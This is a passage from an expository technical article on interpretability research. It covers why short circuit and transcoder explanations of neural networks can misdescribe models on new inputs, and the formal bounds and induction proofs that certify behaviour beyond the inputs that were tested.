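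The learned solutions were fragile on the odd-or-even task. In training, each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1. Accuracy fell as the researchers moved this probability away from 50%, and it also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which processes symbols one at a time and carries a state forward, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write down each state and rely mainly on recent ones.

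A likely reason is that the shallow transformers count all the 1s at once and then work out whether the total is odd. That procedure is correct for every sequence, but the network has to learn from examples which totals are odd, and some totals are very rare in training. Fewer than one in 50,000 random sequences of 100 symbols contain more than seventy 1s. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy across different numbers of 1s and found that the networks failed on unfamiliar counts.

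An explanation such as "count the 1s and check whether the total is odd" would hide this limit because it omits how the network does the checking. The researcher has to check whether each step is a general procedure or closer to a table of familiar cases. The problem also occurs outside automata. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a growing number of studies in which language models rely on brittle shortcuts, including studies of mathematical problems where high scores often drop when the size or structure of the problem changes.

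### How shortness helps to find failures

One point in favor of short explanations is that Gao and colleagues could predict the failures only because their circuit was small enough to understand. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took one researcher roughly a day. Circuits from dense models with the same overall capability are about 16 times larger at the same task performance. By reading the small circuit, the researchers found a weakness that they then also found in dense models, without having to analyze those models' circuits.

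The studies of language models are consistent with this reply. Sasaki and colleagues could use two broad cues to identify the kind of comparison that the models get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues, whose explanation involved thousands of neurons for each operation, found only a slight average difference between the sums that a model got right and those it got wrong. These are few cases, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the length of their explanations. Still, it is reasonable to value a short explanation because it makes failures easier to find, without treating its shortness as evidence that there are none.

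The benefit also depends on whether the explanation describes the complete model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on three other tasks, found that small circuits obtained in this way can misdescribe the models they come from. The bracket circuit leaves out 283 edges between its channels and the rest of the network, as well as other components with a further 1,217 edges. Any of these could have corrected the average on long lists, so Gao and colleagues had to run the complete model to find out whether it would fail.

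## Checking whether the explanation still describes the network on new inputs

The short explanation of the bracket-averaging circuit still described the model on long lists, even though the model's answers there were wrong. Other explanations match a network on every input they cover but not on others. A preference for short explanations makes this more likely, because leaving out a part of the network that never affects the covered outputs saves bits.

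### Why the shortest explanation omits an unused branch

Suppose a network takes a whole number n and outputs 2n if n is at most 9,999, but outputs 0 if n is larger. A researcher has checked it on 10,000 inputs, none of them above 9,999. Both of these expressions match every output:

`2*n`

`2*n*(n<10000)`

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the second expression describes the network on all inputs. It takes 104 bits, while the first takes 24. Neither needs corrections, so the two-part code selects the first. A code designed for rules of this kind could shorten the extra clause, but it would still have to include the threshold, and specifying one of 10,000 values takes about 13 bits.

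Including the branch adds 80 bits to the explanation and saves no corrections, whether the researcher checks ten numbers below 10,000 or all of them. As with the leap-year rule, a few exceptions may not be enough to justify including the branch. If two covered inputs are above 9,999 and each takes 30 bits to correct, the short expression and its corrections take 84 bits, compared with 104 for the version with the branch. A researcher could therefore see the branch run twice and treat both cases as noise. If the source yields a number above 9,999 once in a million draws, the chance that 10,000 draws contain one or more is about 1%.

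The Occam bound covers only new inputs drawn from the same source, so it cannot reveal the branch. Looking inside the network may not reveal it either. If the network computes the comparison n < 10,000 as a separate step, the result is 1 on every input from that source. Researchers often measure a component's importance by replacing its value with its average over many inputs, which is called *mean ablation*. Here the average is also 1, so the replacement changes nothing and the comparison looks unimportant. To find the branch, a researcher would have to notice that the component never varies and ask which inputs would make it vary.

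### Simplified bracket models

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of explanations on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict the type of a closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening partner.

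The researchers tested the models on three kinds of string. Some had the same order of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. Others had a new order, and others had deeper nesting than any training string. The models were perfect on familiar orders, almost perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

The models seem to solve the task in two steps. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is. The second layer then searches for the most recent bracket at the current depth by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a similar list for each earlier position, the key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives.

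Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in several ways and ran each simplified model alongside the original. In one version, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which these varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but it often departed from the original on new ones, where the original remained almost perfect. Anyone who took the four dimensions as an explanation would have underestimated how well the original model generalizes.

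Another version gave all the attention to the single best-matching bracket. It matched the original on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate at unseen depths. In some of those cases, the original gave the most attention to the correct bracket but still made the wrong prediction because it also gave attention to others. A test on new structures alone would not have shown that the simplified version overestimated the original's accuracy.

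The four-dimensional version probably failed because a direction's variation is a poor guide to its importance. The strongest directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which separates depth 3 from depth 4 but not depth 2 from depth 4. Finer distinctions depend on weaker directions, which matter more in harder strings. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. These weak directions are active on the covered inputs, unlike the branch above 9,999, but they seldom determine the answer there.

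Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the correct bracket. Not every change in the input makes an explanation less accurate, so researchers have to test the specific changes they care about.

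### The indirect-object circuit

Much of the later work concerns a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in 2023 to explain how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, and they explain it in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the remaining name.

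Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this explanation on sentences where it should fail. In one version, they inserted "Mary was happy" before John's second appearance, so both names occur twice and removing repeated names leaves none. In another, Mary occurs three times. They ran the model and the circuit on 200 sentences of each kind and measured the logit difference, the logarithm of how many times more probable "Mary" is than "John". Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match gives 1.

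| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The three-step explanation, the circuit and the model agree on the original sentences but differ on the new ones. For the second kind of sentence, the explanation does not predict a name, while the model predicts the right one with about 89% confidence and the circuit does even better. As Mary's name appears more often, the model's preference for it falls by almost two thirds, while the circuit's preference hardly changes.

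The circuit succeeds because of the way researchers test it. In the original sentences, only the second "John" has an important path to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes that path and leaves out the corresponding paths from other names. To test the circuit alone, researchers apply mean ablation to everything outside it, which in the new sentences blocks the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit detects only the repeated "John" and suppresses it, leaving "Mary", the right answer.

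In the complete model, one of the suppression heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head favours "John" by more than two to one. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", where S2 stands for the second mention of the subject. The test itself produces the effect, and the model does not use it to solve the task.

They nevertheless conclude that the model adapts one mechanism to several kinds of sentence instead of using a new mechanism for each. When they searched for circuits on the new sentences, the heads with the largest effects were the same as before, and all 26 heads and 110 connections of the original circuit reappeared. The sentences with two Marys required 10 more connections, mostly so that the heads could detect that Mary was repeated, and those with three required 20. The extended circuits had a faithfulness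 of 0.765 and 0.778.

That is good evidence that the explanation identified the right components, but it doesn't make the original circuit a good predictor on the new sentences. Like the branch above 9,999, the 10 extra connections make the circuit larger without improving anything on the original sentences, so a search for a small circuit omits them. Nainani and colleagues learned that the connections were missing by testing sentences in which they matter.

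### Later tests of circuits

Blocking signals outside a circuit can also mislead researchers who are choosing between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task by their faithfulness scores and by how often they reproduced the intact model's answers on held-out prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

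How reliably a score ranks circuits depends heavily on the replacement values. On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of a published one. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that had persisted. Their measure of which circuit is better also uses replaced signals, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem.

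A circuit can misdescribe a model even on the kind of sentence used to find it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the published indirect-object circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. In most of the second group, the circuit outputs the right name and the model outputs the wrong one, so the circuit describes how to do the task better than it describes the model.

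Such errors are easy to miss because they are rare. In one test set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 mistakes. A circuit that gave the correct answer in those cases and matched the model everywhere else would still agree with it more than 99% of the time. A search that rewards average agreement can therefore drop the parts that produce the mistakes with little effect on the circuit's score.

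The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. On a set of science questions where another model was wrong 38.4% of the time, a circuit reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Models also tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and comparing answers of similar certainty narrowed several of the gaps. But when Zhang and colleagues restored the output of selected heads at selected places in the sentence, 63 additions in all, the share of mistakes that the indirect-object circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

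In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extended the comparison between kinds of sentence to more tasks and larger models. They prepared 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on prompts from the other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

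One task was to recall which object is in which box. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. "The model looks up the box and reports its contents" would accurately summarise the behaviour in both cases, but the circuit for the first object doesn't account for the model's answers about the eighth.

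Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can combine separate mechanisms. They mixed prompts from the box task with simple additions and searched for one circuit that covered both. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. Most of its connections came from those two separate circuits, which did not work on each other's tasks. So even when one circuit scores well on a mixed set of covered inputs, the network may be using two mechanisms, and either may be the one that matters on a new input.

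These transfer tests also rely on ablation, so some of the failures may be artefacts of the kind that Nainani and colleagues found. Comparing circuits by their connections can also mislead, because circuits with different connections can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked almost as well on other kinds of word as on the kind used to extract it. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance.

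Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method correctly detected two mechanisms. The researchers also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. The test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, not just those in the circuit, so anyone who uses it is testing a longer explanation than the one they report. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

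Evidence is mixed on how much rewording prompts changes the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for one task trigger different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuit less than resampling the same prompts did. Some of the differences between circuits may therefore be sampling noise. A researcher can estimate this noise by repeating the search on the same kind of prompt before trying a new kind.

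A shorter circuit can work better on new inputs than a longer one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for removing components that are not robustly necessary. In both image and language models, the resulting circuits were smaller than the originals and generalized better to new kinds of input. An unstable search can include components that matter only by accident, and removing them makes a circuit shorter and more reliable. The procedure can't restore a component that matters only on inputs the researcher never tried.

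### Sparse replacements that compute something else

Some explanations replace part of the network instead of selecting pieces of it. A *transcoder* is an auxiliary network that reads a layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers study the transcoder in place of the layer because it is easier to understand. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, shows how the preference for few active features can produce a false explanation.

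The layer in Olah's example outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. It can do so with two simple units for each number x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these units almost exactly. Olah then made some of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 in all the others. The layer treats p like any other input, but when p made up 5% of the training inputs, the transcoder developed a feature specifically for it.

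A feature of this kind could add up the first three numbers, subtract 2, apply ReLU, and write the result to the first three outputs. On p, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. The general solution needs three active features to do the same, one for each number. When p makes up 5% of the inputs, using two fewer active features on p lowers the average by 0.1 per input. The training penalty approximates the number of active features, so it rewards this memorization. Olah found that the strength of the effect depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and how heavily training penalizes active features.

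A small change to the input shows the difference between the memorized feature and the layer. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.8, the layer lowers only its first output, but the special feature lowers all three. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The special feature's Jacobian has 1s in all nine places.

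Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians. In this example, the penalty for the six wrong entries would be 6. Computing complete Jacobians for a large network would take too much computation, so the method compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

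Olah notes that a transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by creating features that are barely active but respond steeply to small changes. An exact match may also be undesirable in real networks, where features share neurons and the Jacobian contains by-products of that sharing. Training also compares the Jacobians only on the training inputs, so it can't reveal a branch that none of those inputs comes near. In the doubling example, `2*n` and the full expression both change by 2 for each step in n at every covered input below the threshold.

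Separate transcoders for each layer still have to match the network after every layer, so their procedure can't differ much from the network's. The procedure can differ more with *cross-layer transcoders*, because a feature that reads from an early layer can write directly to the outputs of all later ones. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps.

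The demonstration uses a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduces both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features respond to combinations of a, b, c and d and write the final answer directly, much like a lookup table. The usual penalties favour this solution because they grow with each active feature but grow little when that feature writes to more layers.

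All 16 inputs are covered here, so no further input of the same kind can reveal the mistake in the explanation, but changing the network can. If a researcher blocks the signals from the first layer to the second, the network can no longer find the answer, although the explanation implies that it should.

For language models, the evidence is preliminary. One comparison covered how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, continues the text of a standard software licence. Single-layer transcoders suggested that general features for lists of verbs work together with some memorized text, while a cross-layer transcoder suggested memorization alone. Nobody knows which account is right, but they differ on whether the model is using a general procedure or recalling a stored text, which is what a researcher would want to learn.

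### Features that new inputs need

Sparse autoencoders, like the one that Ladner and Althoff retrained, can also lack a feature that a new input needs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, include this possibility in a bound. They collect the features that appear on a sample of inputs, then run the model using only those features. The bound has the form

R(model) ≤ R(restricted version) + g + Δη

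where R is the average prediction loss, g is the average change in loss caused by using the autoencoder, and Δ is the largest possible change. The last factor, η, is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the collection. It puts a price on omissions, but the researchers estimate it from further draws from the same source. For the doubling network, the corresponding estimate would be close to zero however badly the explanation fails above 9,999.

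When inputs come from a new source, the features may no longer fit the network's activity. An autoencoder or transcoder rebuilds a layer's activity by adding up fixed directions, one for each feature, which it learned from its training inputs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found that new kinds of text (newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements) shift a model's activity towards other directions.

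The repair rotates the features' directions towards those the new inputs use and then refits them, without changing which features are active. For a transcoder on GPT-2 small, the change in prediction loss on prompts designed to induce false statements fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014. A score for whether the listed features drive the model's output rose from 0.737 to 0.963.

Friedman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that fitting a simplification to new data might close some of the gaps they found, and this result supports that suggestion. But the geometric account is incomplete. When Lim and colleagues used only the rotation, the directions matched perfectly but the score for driving the output fell to 0.44. The repair also needs about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new kind of text, so a researcher can't apply it to inputs that nobody has yet collected. *Understanding AI from the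 Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists generalisability among the field's open problems.

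## What it takes to certify behaviour beyond the covered inputs

Under some conditions, the shortest program that fits the covered inputs is certain to be right on inputs of every length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, worked out these conditions for rules that answer yes or no to strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose a researcher knows which class of rules the correct rule belongs to, and knows that that rule's complexity, measured by description length or something similar, is at most c. Then there is a length N(c) such that, if the covered inputs include every string of up to N(c) symbols, the shortest program in the class that fits them all gives the right answer for every string.

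### When the shortest program has to be right

N(c) is the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity c or less disagree on some string of that length or shorter. This length exists because only finitely many rules are that simple. If the correct rule has complexity at most c and the covered inputs include every string of up to N(c) symbols, then the shortest program that fits those inputs computes the correct rule. The program can't be more complex than the correct rule, because the correct rule also fits the inputs. Both therefore have complexity at most c, and if they were different they would disagree on at least one covered input.

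No other method can always succeed with shorter strings. When the strings are shorter than N(c), two different rules within the limit fit the same data, so a method that picks either one will be wrong if the other is correct.

For finite automata, such as the two-state machine that tracks whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, complexity is the number of states. Chen and colleagues show that if two automata with at most c states each agree on every string of up to 2c − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings. To see why, pool the states of both automata and group together those that give the same answers for every continuation of up to k symbols. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, "yes" and "no". If there is only one, the automata never disagree. Otherwise, each time k goes up by one, either at least one group splits or the grouping is final. There can't be more than 2c groups,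 so the grouping is final by k = 2c − 2, and any two automata that differ must do so on a string of at most that length.

With c = 2, the required length is 2, and there are seven strings to cover, including the empty one. "An odd number of 1s" and "exactly one 1" give the same answers on all seven. The odd-number rule needs two states and the exactly-one rule needs three, so a search for the smallest automaton returns the odd-number rule. If the researcher knows that the correct rule needs at most two states, the returned rule is certain to be correct. If the correct rule is "exactly one 1", the search still returns the odd-number rule, which gives the wrong answer for 111. With c = 3, the required length is 4, and 111 is one of the 31 strings to cover. The search doesn't use c, but without c nobody can tell whether there is enough data.

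The number of strings to cover is 2^(2c−1) − 1, which for c = 20 is about 550 billion.

### Classes with no usable bound

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings with nested parts, such as matched brackets. N(c) is finite for these grammars too, but no program can compute it, or even an upper limit on it, for every c. If a program could, we could decide whether any two grammars produce the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length. But this problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it for every pair of grammars.

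Chen and colleagues prove that the link holds in both directions. If a program can decide whether two rules in a class are equivalent, it can go through all pairs of rules up to complexity c, discard the equivalent pairs, and search each remaining pair for the shortest input on which the two rules differ. The longest of these inputs gives N(c). For context-free grammars, the shortest consistent grammar eventually becomes the right one as longer strings come in, but no general method can calculate when that has happened.

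C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use as a model of transformers. Its programs count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare the counts. Chen and colleagues prove bounds for two restricted classes of these programs. A one-layer program in their class answers "yes" to a string of length n if

a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program tests whether more than half of the symbols are 1s. Strings of length proportional to T² are enough to identify any such program. For the two-layer class, with K comparisons in the first layer, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K.

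Programs in that two-layer class cannot compare a difference between counts with a fixed number, as in "at most four more opening brackets than closing ones". *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for general two-layer programs, which can make such comparisons. The proof turns each polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether such a solution exists. The result also holds for two-layer transformers that do not round inside their attention.

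For transformers that round everywhere, as real ones do, there is a bound on how long the tested inputs must be, but Yang and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The rule "at least 2^p a's" takes only about p bits to write down. It rejects every string shorter than 2^p symbols, as would a rule that rejects everything. With p = 30, the shortest string on which the two rules differ has more than a billion symbols.

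Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, discuss a rule for which a bound on the number of training strings exists but seems too large to help. The rule accepts strings that contain an even number of a's and no more than k of them. An earlier theory predicted that transformers would learn this rule and extend it to longer strings, but in experiments they fail to do so even at k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues reduced the bound from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the rule by writing repetitive strings in compressed form and showing that short compressed strings are enough to tell rules apart. The new bound still grows exponentially with k for the even-number rule, but it grows polynomially for a rule that only checks whether there are more than k a's, which transformers extend to longer strings much better.

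Covering a finite set of strings is sometimes enough to certify behaviour on all strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers that round every number and have no built-in information about position. As one of these transformers reads, its record of the text moves through a chain of states and never returns to an earlier one. If two of them agree on every string up to a length C, which depends on their sizes, they agree on all strings.

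Henry and colleagues also prove a version for random strings, in which the length of the strings matters more than how many there are. Suppose there are two symbols and C is 20. In the worst case, a random string of 20 symbols reaches the end of the chain only if every symbol is the right one, which happens about once in a million strings. At least half of all random strings of 40 symbols reach it. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings required by a factor of more than 500,000. The formulas do not yet give realistic figures for actual networks, because they contain very large constants that depend on the number format.

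### The premises an explanation usually lacks

The theorem assumes that the class of rules is known, that the complexity of the correct rule has a known limit, that the covered inputs include every string up to the required length, and that the program is the shortest that fits them. When the goal is to explain a network, the correct rule is the network's own behaviour.

A researcher often knows the class, because the network's architecture determines it. The covered inputs are usually only a sample. The explanation is usually the shortest anyone has found, and proving that nothing shorter exists is hard even for automata. But the explanation does not have to be the shortest. If it and the network both have a complexity of at most c and agree on every string up to N(c), they are the same rule.

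The limit on the network's complexity is much harder to supply, because a network can be more complex than a short explanation of it. Suppose a network correctly answers whether a string has an odd number of 1s when there are at most 100 of them, but answers "no" whenever there are more. An automaton for the explanation "an odd number of 1s" needs two states, while one that matches the network needs about a hundred. The explanation and the network agree on every string of up to 100 symbols and first differ on a string of 101 1s.

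The network's size limits how many states it can have, but this limit is too large to be useful. A small recurrent network that carries ten 16-bit numbers from one symbol to the next could have up to 2^160 states. The automaton theorem would then require checking strings of up to about 3 × 10^48 symbols.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

If the missing premise is that the network is simple, one response is to train for simplicity. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In the simplest language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another adds an equal run of c's. Two consist of matched brackets, one with a single type of bracket and the other with two. The fifth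 contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and the last is a tiny fragment of English.

For each language, the researchers had an exact network, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They placed one copy among random networks and ran an evolutionary search that could change both the wiring and the weights. Three versions of the search minimised the prediction loss on the training data plus a penalty. The description-length penalty is the number of bits needed to write down the whole network, with each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes many because it is 1,117/50,000. The two standard penalties, L1 and L2, add up the weights' absolute values and their squares, respectively. A fourth version had no penalty, only a cap on the network's size.

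The table compares the size of the exact network with the size of the network selected under the description-length penalty. The other columns show how far each selected network's test loss was from the best possible value.

| Language | Exact network (bits) | Selected network (bits) | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
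| a's, b's, c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One bracket type | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two bracket types | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Tiny English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The description-length penalty did best on every language, and on the first three it kept a network the same size as the exact network. This is less surprising given that searches with the same kind of penalty had produced all three of those exact networks.

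For two bracket types, the search replaced the exact network with a shorter one that predicts slightly worse. The shorter network takes 252 fewer bits to encode and adds fewer than 9 bits to the encoding of the training data, so its total length under the two-part code is lower. On the English fragment, the selected network assigned zero probability to at least one correct continuation. Penalising description length makes the search less likely to select a network that memorises chance patterns in the data, but the search can still select a short approximation over a longer exact solution.

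The tests also reveal little about long inputs. For brackets, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. For a's and b's, the test included runs up to 1,000 symbols longer than any in training, but it weighted each string by its probability, so runs of more than 20 a's had a combined weight of about 0.08%. The L1 network for this language had a loss only 0.2% from the best possible, yet it too gave some correct continuation a probability of zero.

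Ordinary gradient training can't minimise this description length directly, because the length changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues started gradient training from exact networks on the three simplest languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. Every time, training moved the network away from the exact solution and the test loss rose. For transformers, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives give compression that approaches the best possible, up to a constant, as resources grow, but warns that these objectives may be hard to optimise.

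A researcher with an ordinary trained network therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the network being simple. The strongest of the three main ways to get it is to run the network on every input.

### Checking every input

Some tasks have few enough inputs to check completely. Addition modulo 101 has 10,201 input pairs, and a computer can run the network on all of them in seconds. Checking every pair shows whether the network is right and whether the explanation matches its outputs, however long the explanation is.

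The result of an exhaustive check applies to the network in the exact form tested. If someone later stores its parameters in a coarser number format, near-ties between two answers could come out differently, so the check has to be repeated. The check also can't distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed.

Checking every input is impractical when there are too many of them. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, and checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. A compact proof like those Gross and colleagues built can sometimes replace the full check. Because errors accumulate in these proofs, the researchers suggest that future work might estimate typical behaviour instead, which would support a weaker claim.

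### Proof by induction on the length of the input

Induction can cover inputs of every length with a finite number of checks. The column-by-column binary adder with the eight-entry table is a simple example. Let W be the number formed by the digits it has written after k columns, and let r be the carry. The claim to prove is that

W + r × 2^k = the sum of the last k digits of each input, read as numbers

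Before the first column, the carry is 0 and so are both sides. Suppose the claim holds after k columns, and the next column contains the digits x and y. The table gives a digit s and a new carry r′. For each of the eight entries, anyone can check that

s + 2r′ = x + y + r

The left side of the claim grows by s × 2^k + r′ × 2^(k+1) − r × 2^k, which equals (x + y) × 2^k. The right side grows by the same amount, so the claim also holds after k + 1 columns. Once the adder has gone through all the columns and written the last carry, its output is the full sum, so the eight checks and this algebra prove that the adder is correct for numbers of any length.

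The proof covers a network only if the network repeats this step. Suppose a transformer adds decimal numbers and writes the answer from right to left, one digit per token. Its explanation might be that it adds the two digits in the current column and works out the carry from the previous column. The carry is 1 if the previous two digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the digit written below them is 0. The next digit depends on the two current digits, the two previous ones, and whether a carry entered the previous column. That makes 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 cases, plus 100 for the first column.

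Running all these cases is easy. The hard part is to prove that nothing else in the text affects the digit, however long the numbers are. Attention gives every token some weight. If the correct token scores g points higher than each of the others, its weight in a text of n tokens is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 10, e^g is about 22,026. Suppose the researcher can prove from the parameters that the network still writes the right digit when up to 10% of the weight goes to other tokens. That share stays below 10% for texts of up to 2,448 tokens. Two numbers of L digits, their sum and the two signs take up to 3L + 3 tokens, so the proof covers numbers of up to 815 digits. If the network can read 8,192 tokens, numbers of up to 2,729 digits would fit, but the proof does not cover those with 816 digits or more.

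Precision can impose other limits. The imaginary transformer reads its carry from digits it has already written, so a small error in one column disappears when it writes a definite digit. A network that passes the carry along as an internal number might add an error of 0.001 in each column. After 500 columns the error would reach 0.5, and the same number could then represent a carry of 0 or a carry of 1. The claim the researcher proves by induction must therefore limit the error as well as specify the value of the carry.

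In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) proved a result of this kind for trained networks. Their system has a neural controller that chooses the next instruction, while ordinary code moves pointers and writes digits on a scratchpad. For addition, the controller receives one digit from each number, the carry and the output cell. They trained it on 200 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits.

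The researchers trained two versions. In one, the controller loops through all the columns and keeps its internal memory throughout. In the recursive version, the adding program calls itself after each column, and every call starts with a blank memory. Both versions were right on every addition they tried, with numbers of up to 5,000 digits.

Only the recursive version has been proven correct at every length. Each of its calls takes a fixed number of steps and depends only on what the controller can see, so there are finitely many situations to check. The researchers listed them by starting with everything the controller could see at the outset and repeatedly adding whatever could follow. The proof required the list to include every reachable situation, and the trained controller chose the correct instruction in all of them. The looping version's memory depends on every column it has processed,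 so each additional column can create an unchecked situation.

The difference also showed up in sorting tests. Both versions of a sorting program called quicksort sorted every test list of seven items. The looping version sorted 73% of lists of 11 items and 3% of lists of 25, while the recursive version sorted every list, including those of 70 items, the longest tested.

Cai and colleagues had to design their training examples around recursion and spell out every step of the procedure in them. Interpretability researchers usually study networks that nobody built with a proof in mind. The method also needs a manageable number of situations, so it does not work for inputs such as photographs or speech. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) also relies on a purpose-built setup. It gives explicit instructions for addition and multiplication,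 proves them correct, and supports the proofs with numerical checks for numbers of up to 10 bits.

### Tests that target the explanation's assumptions

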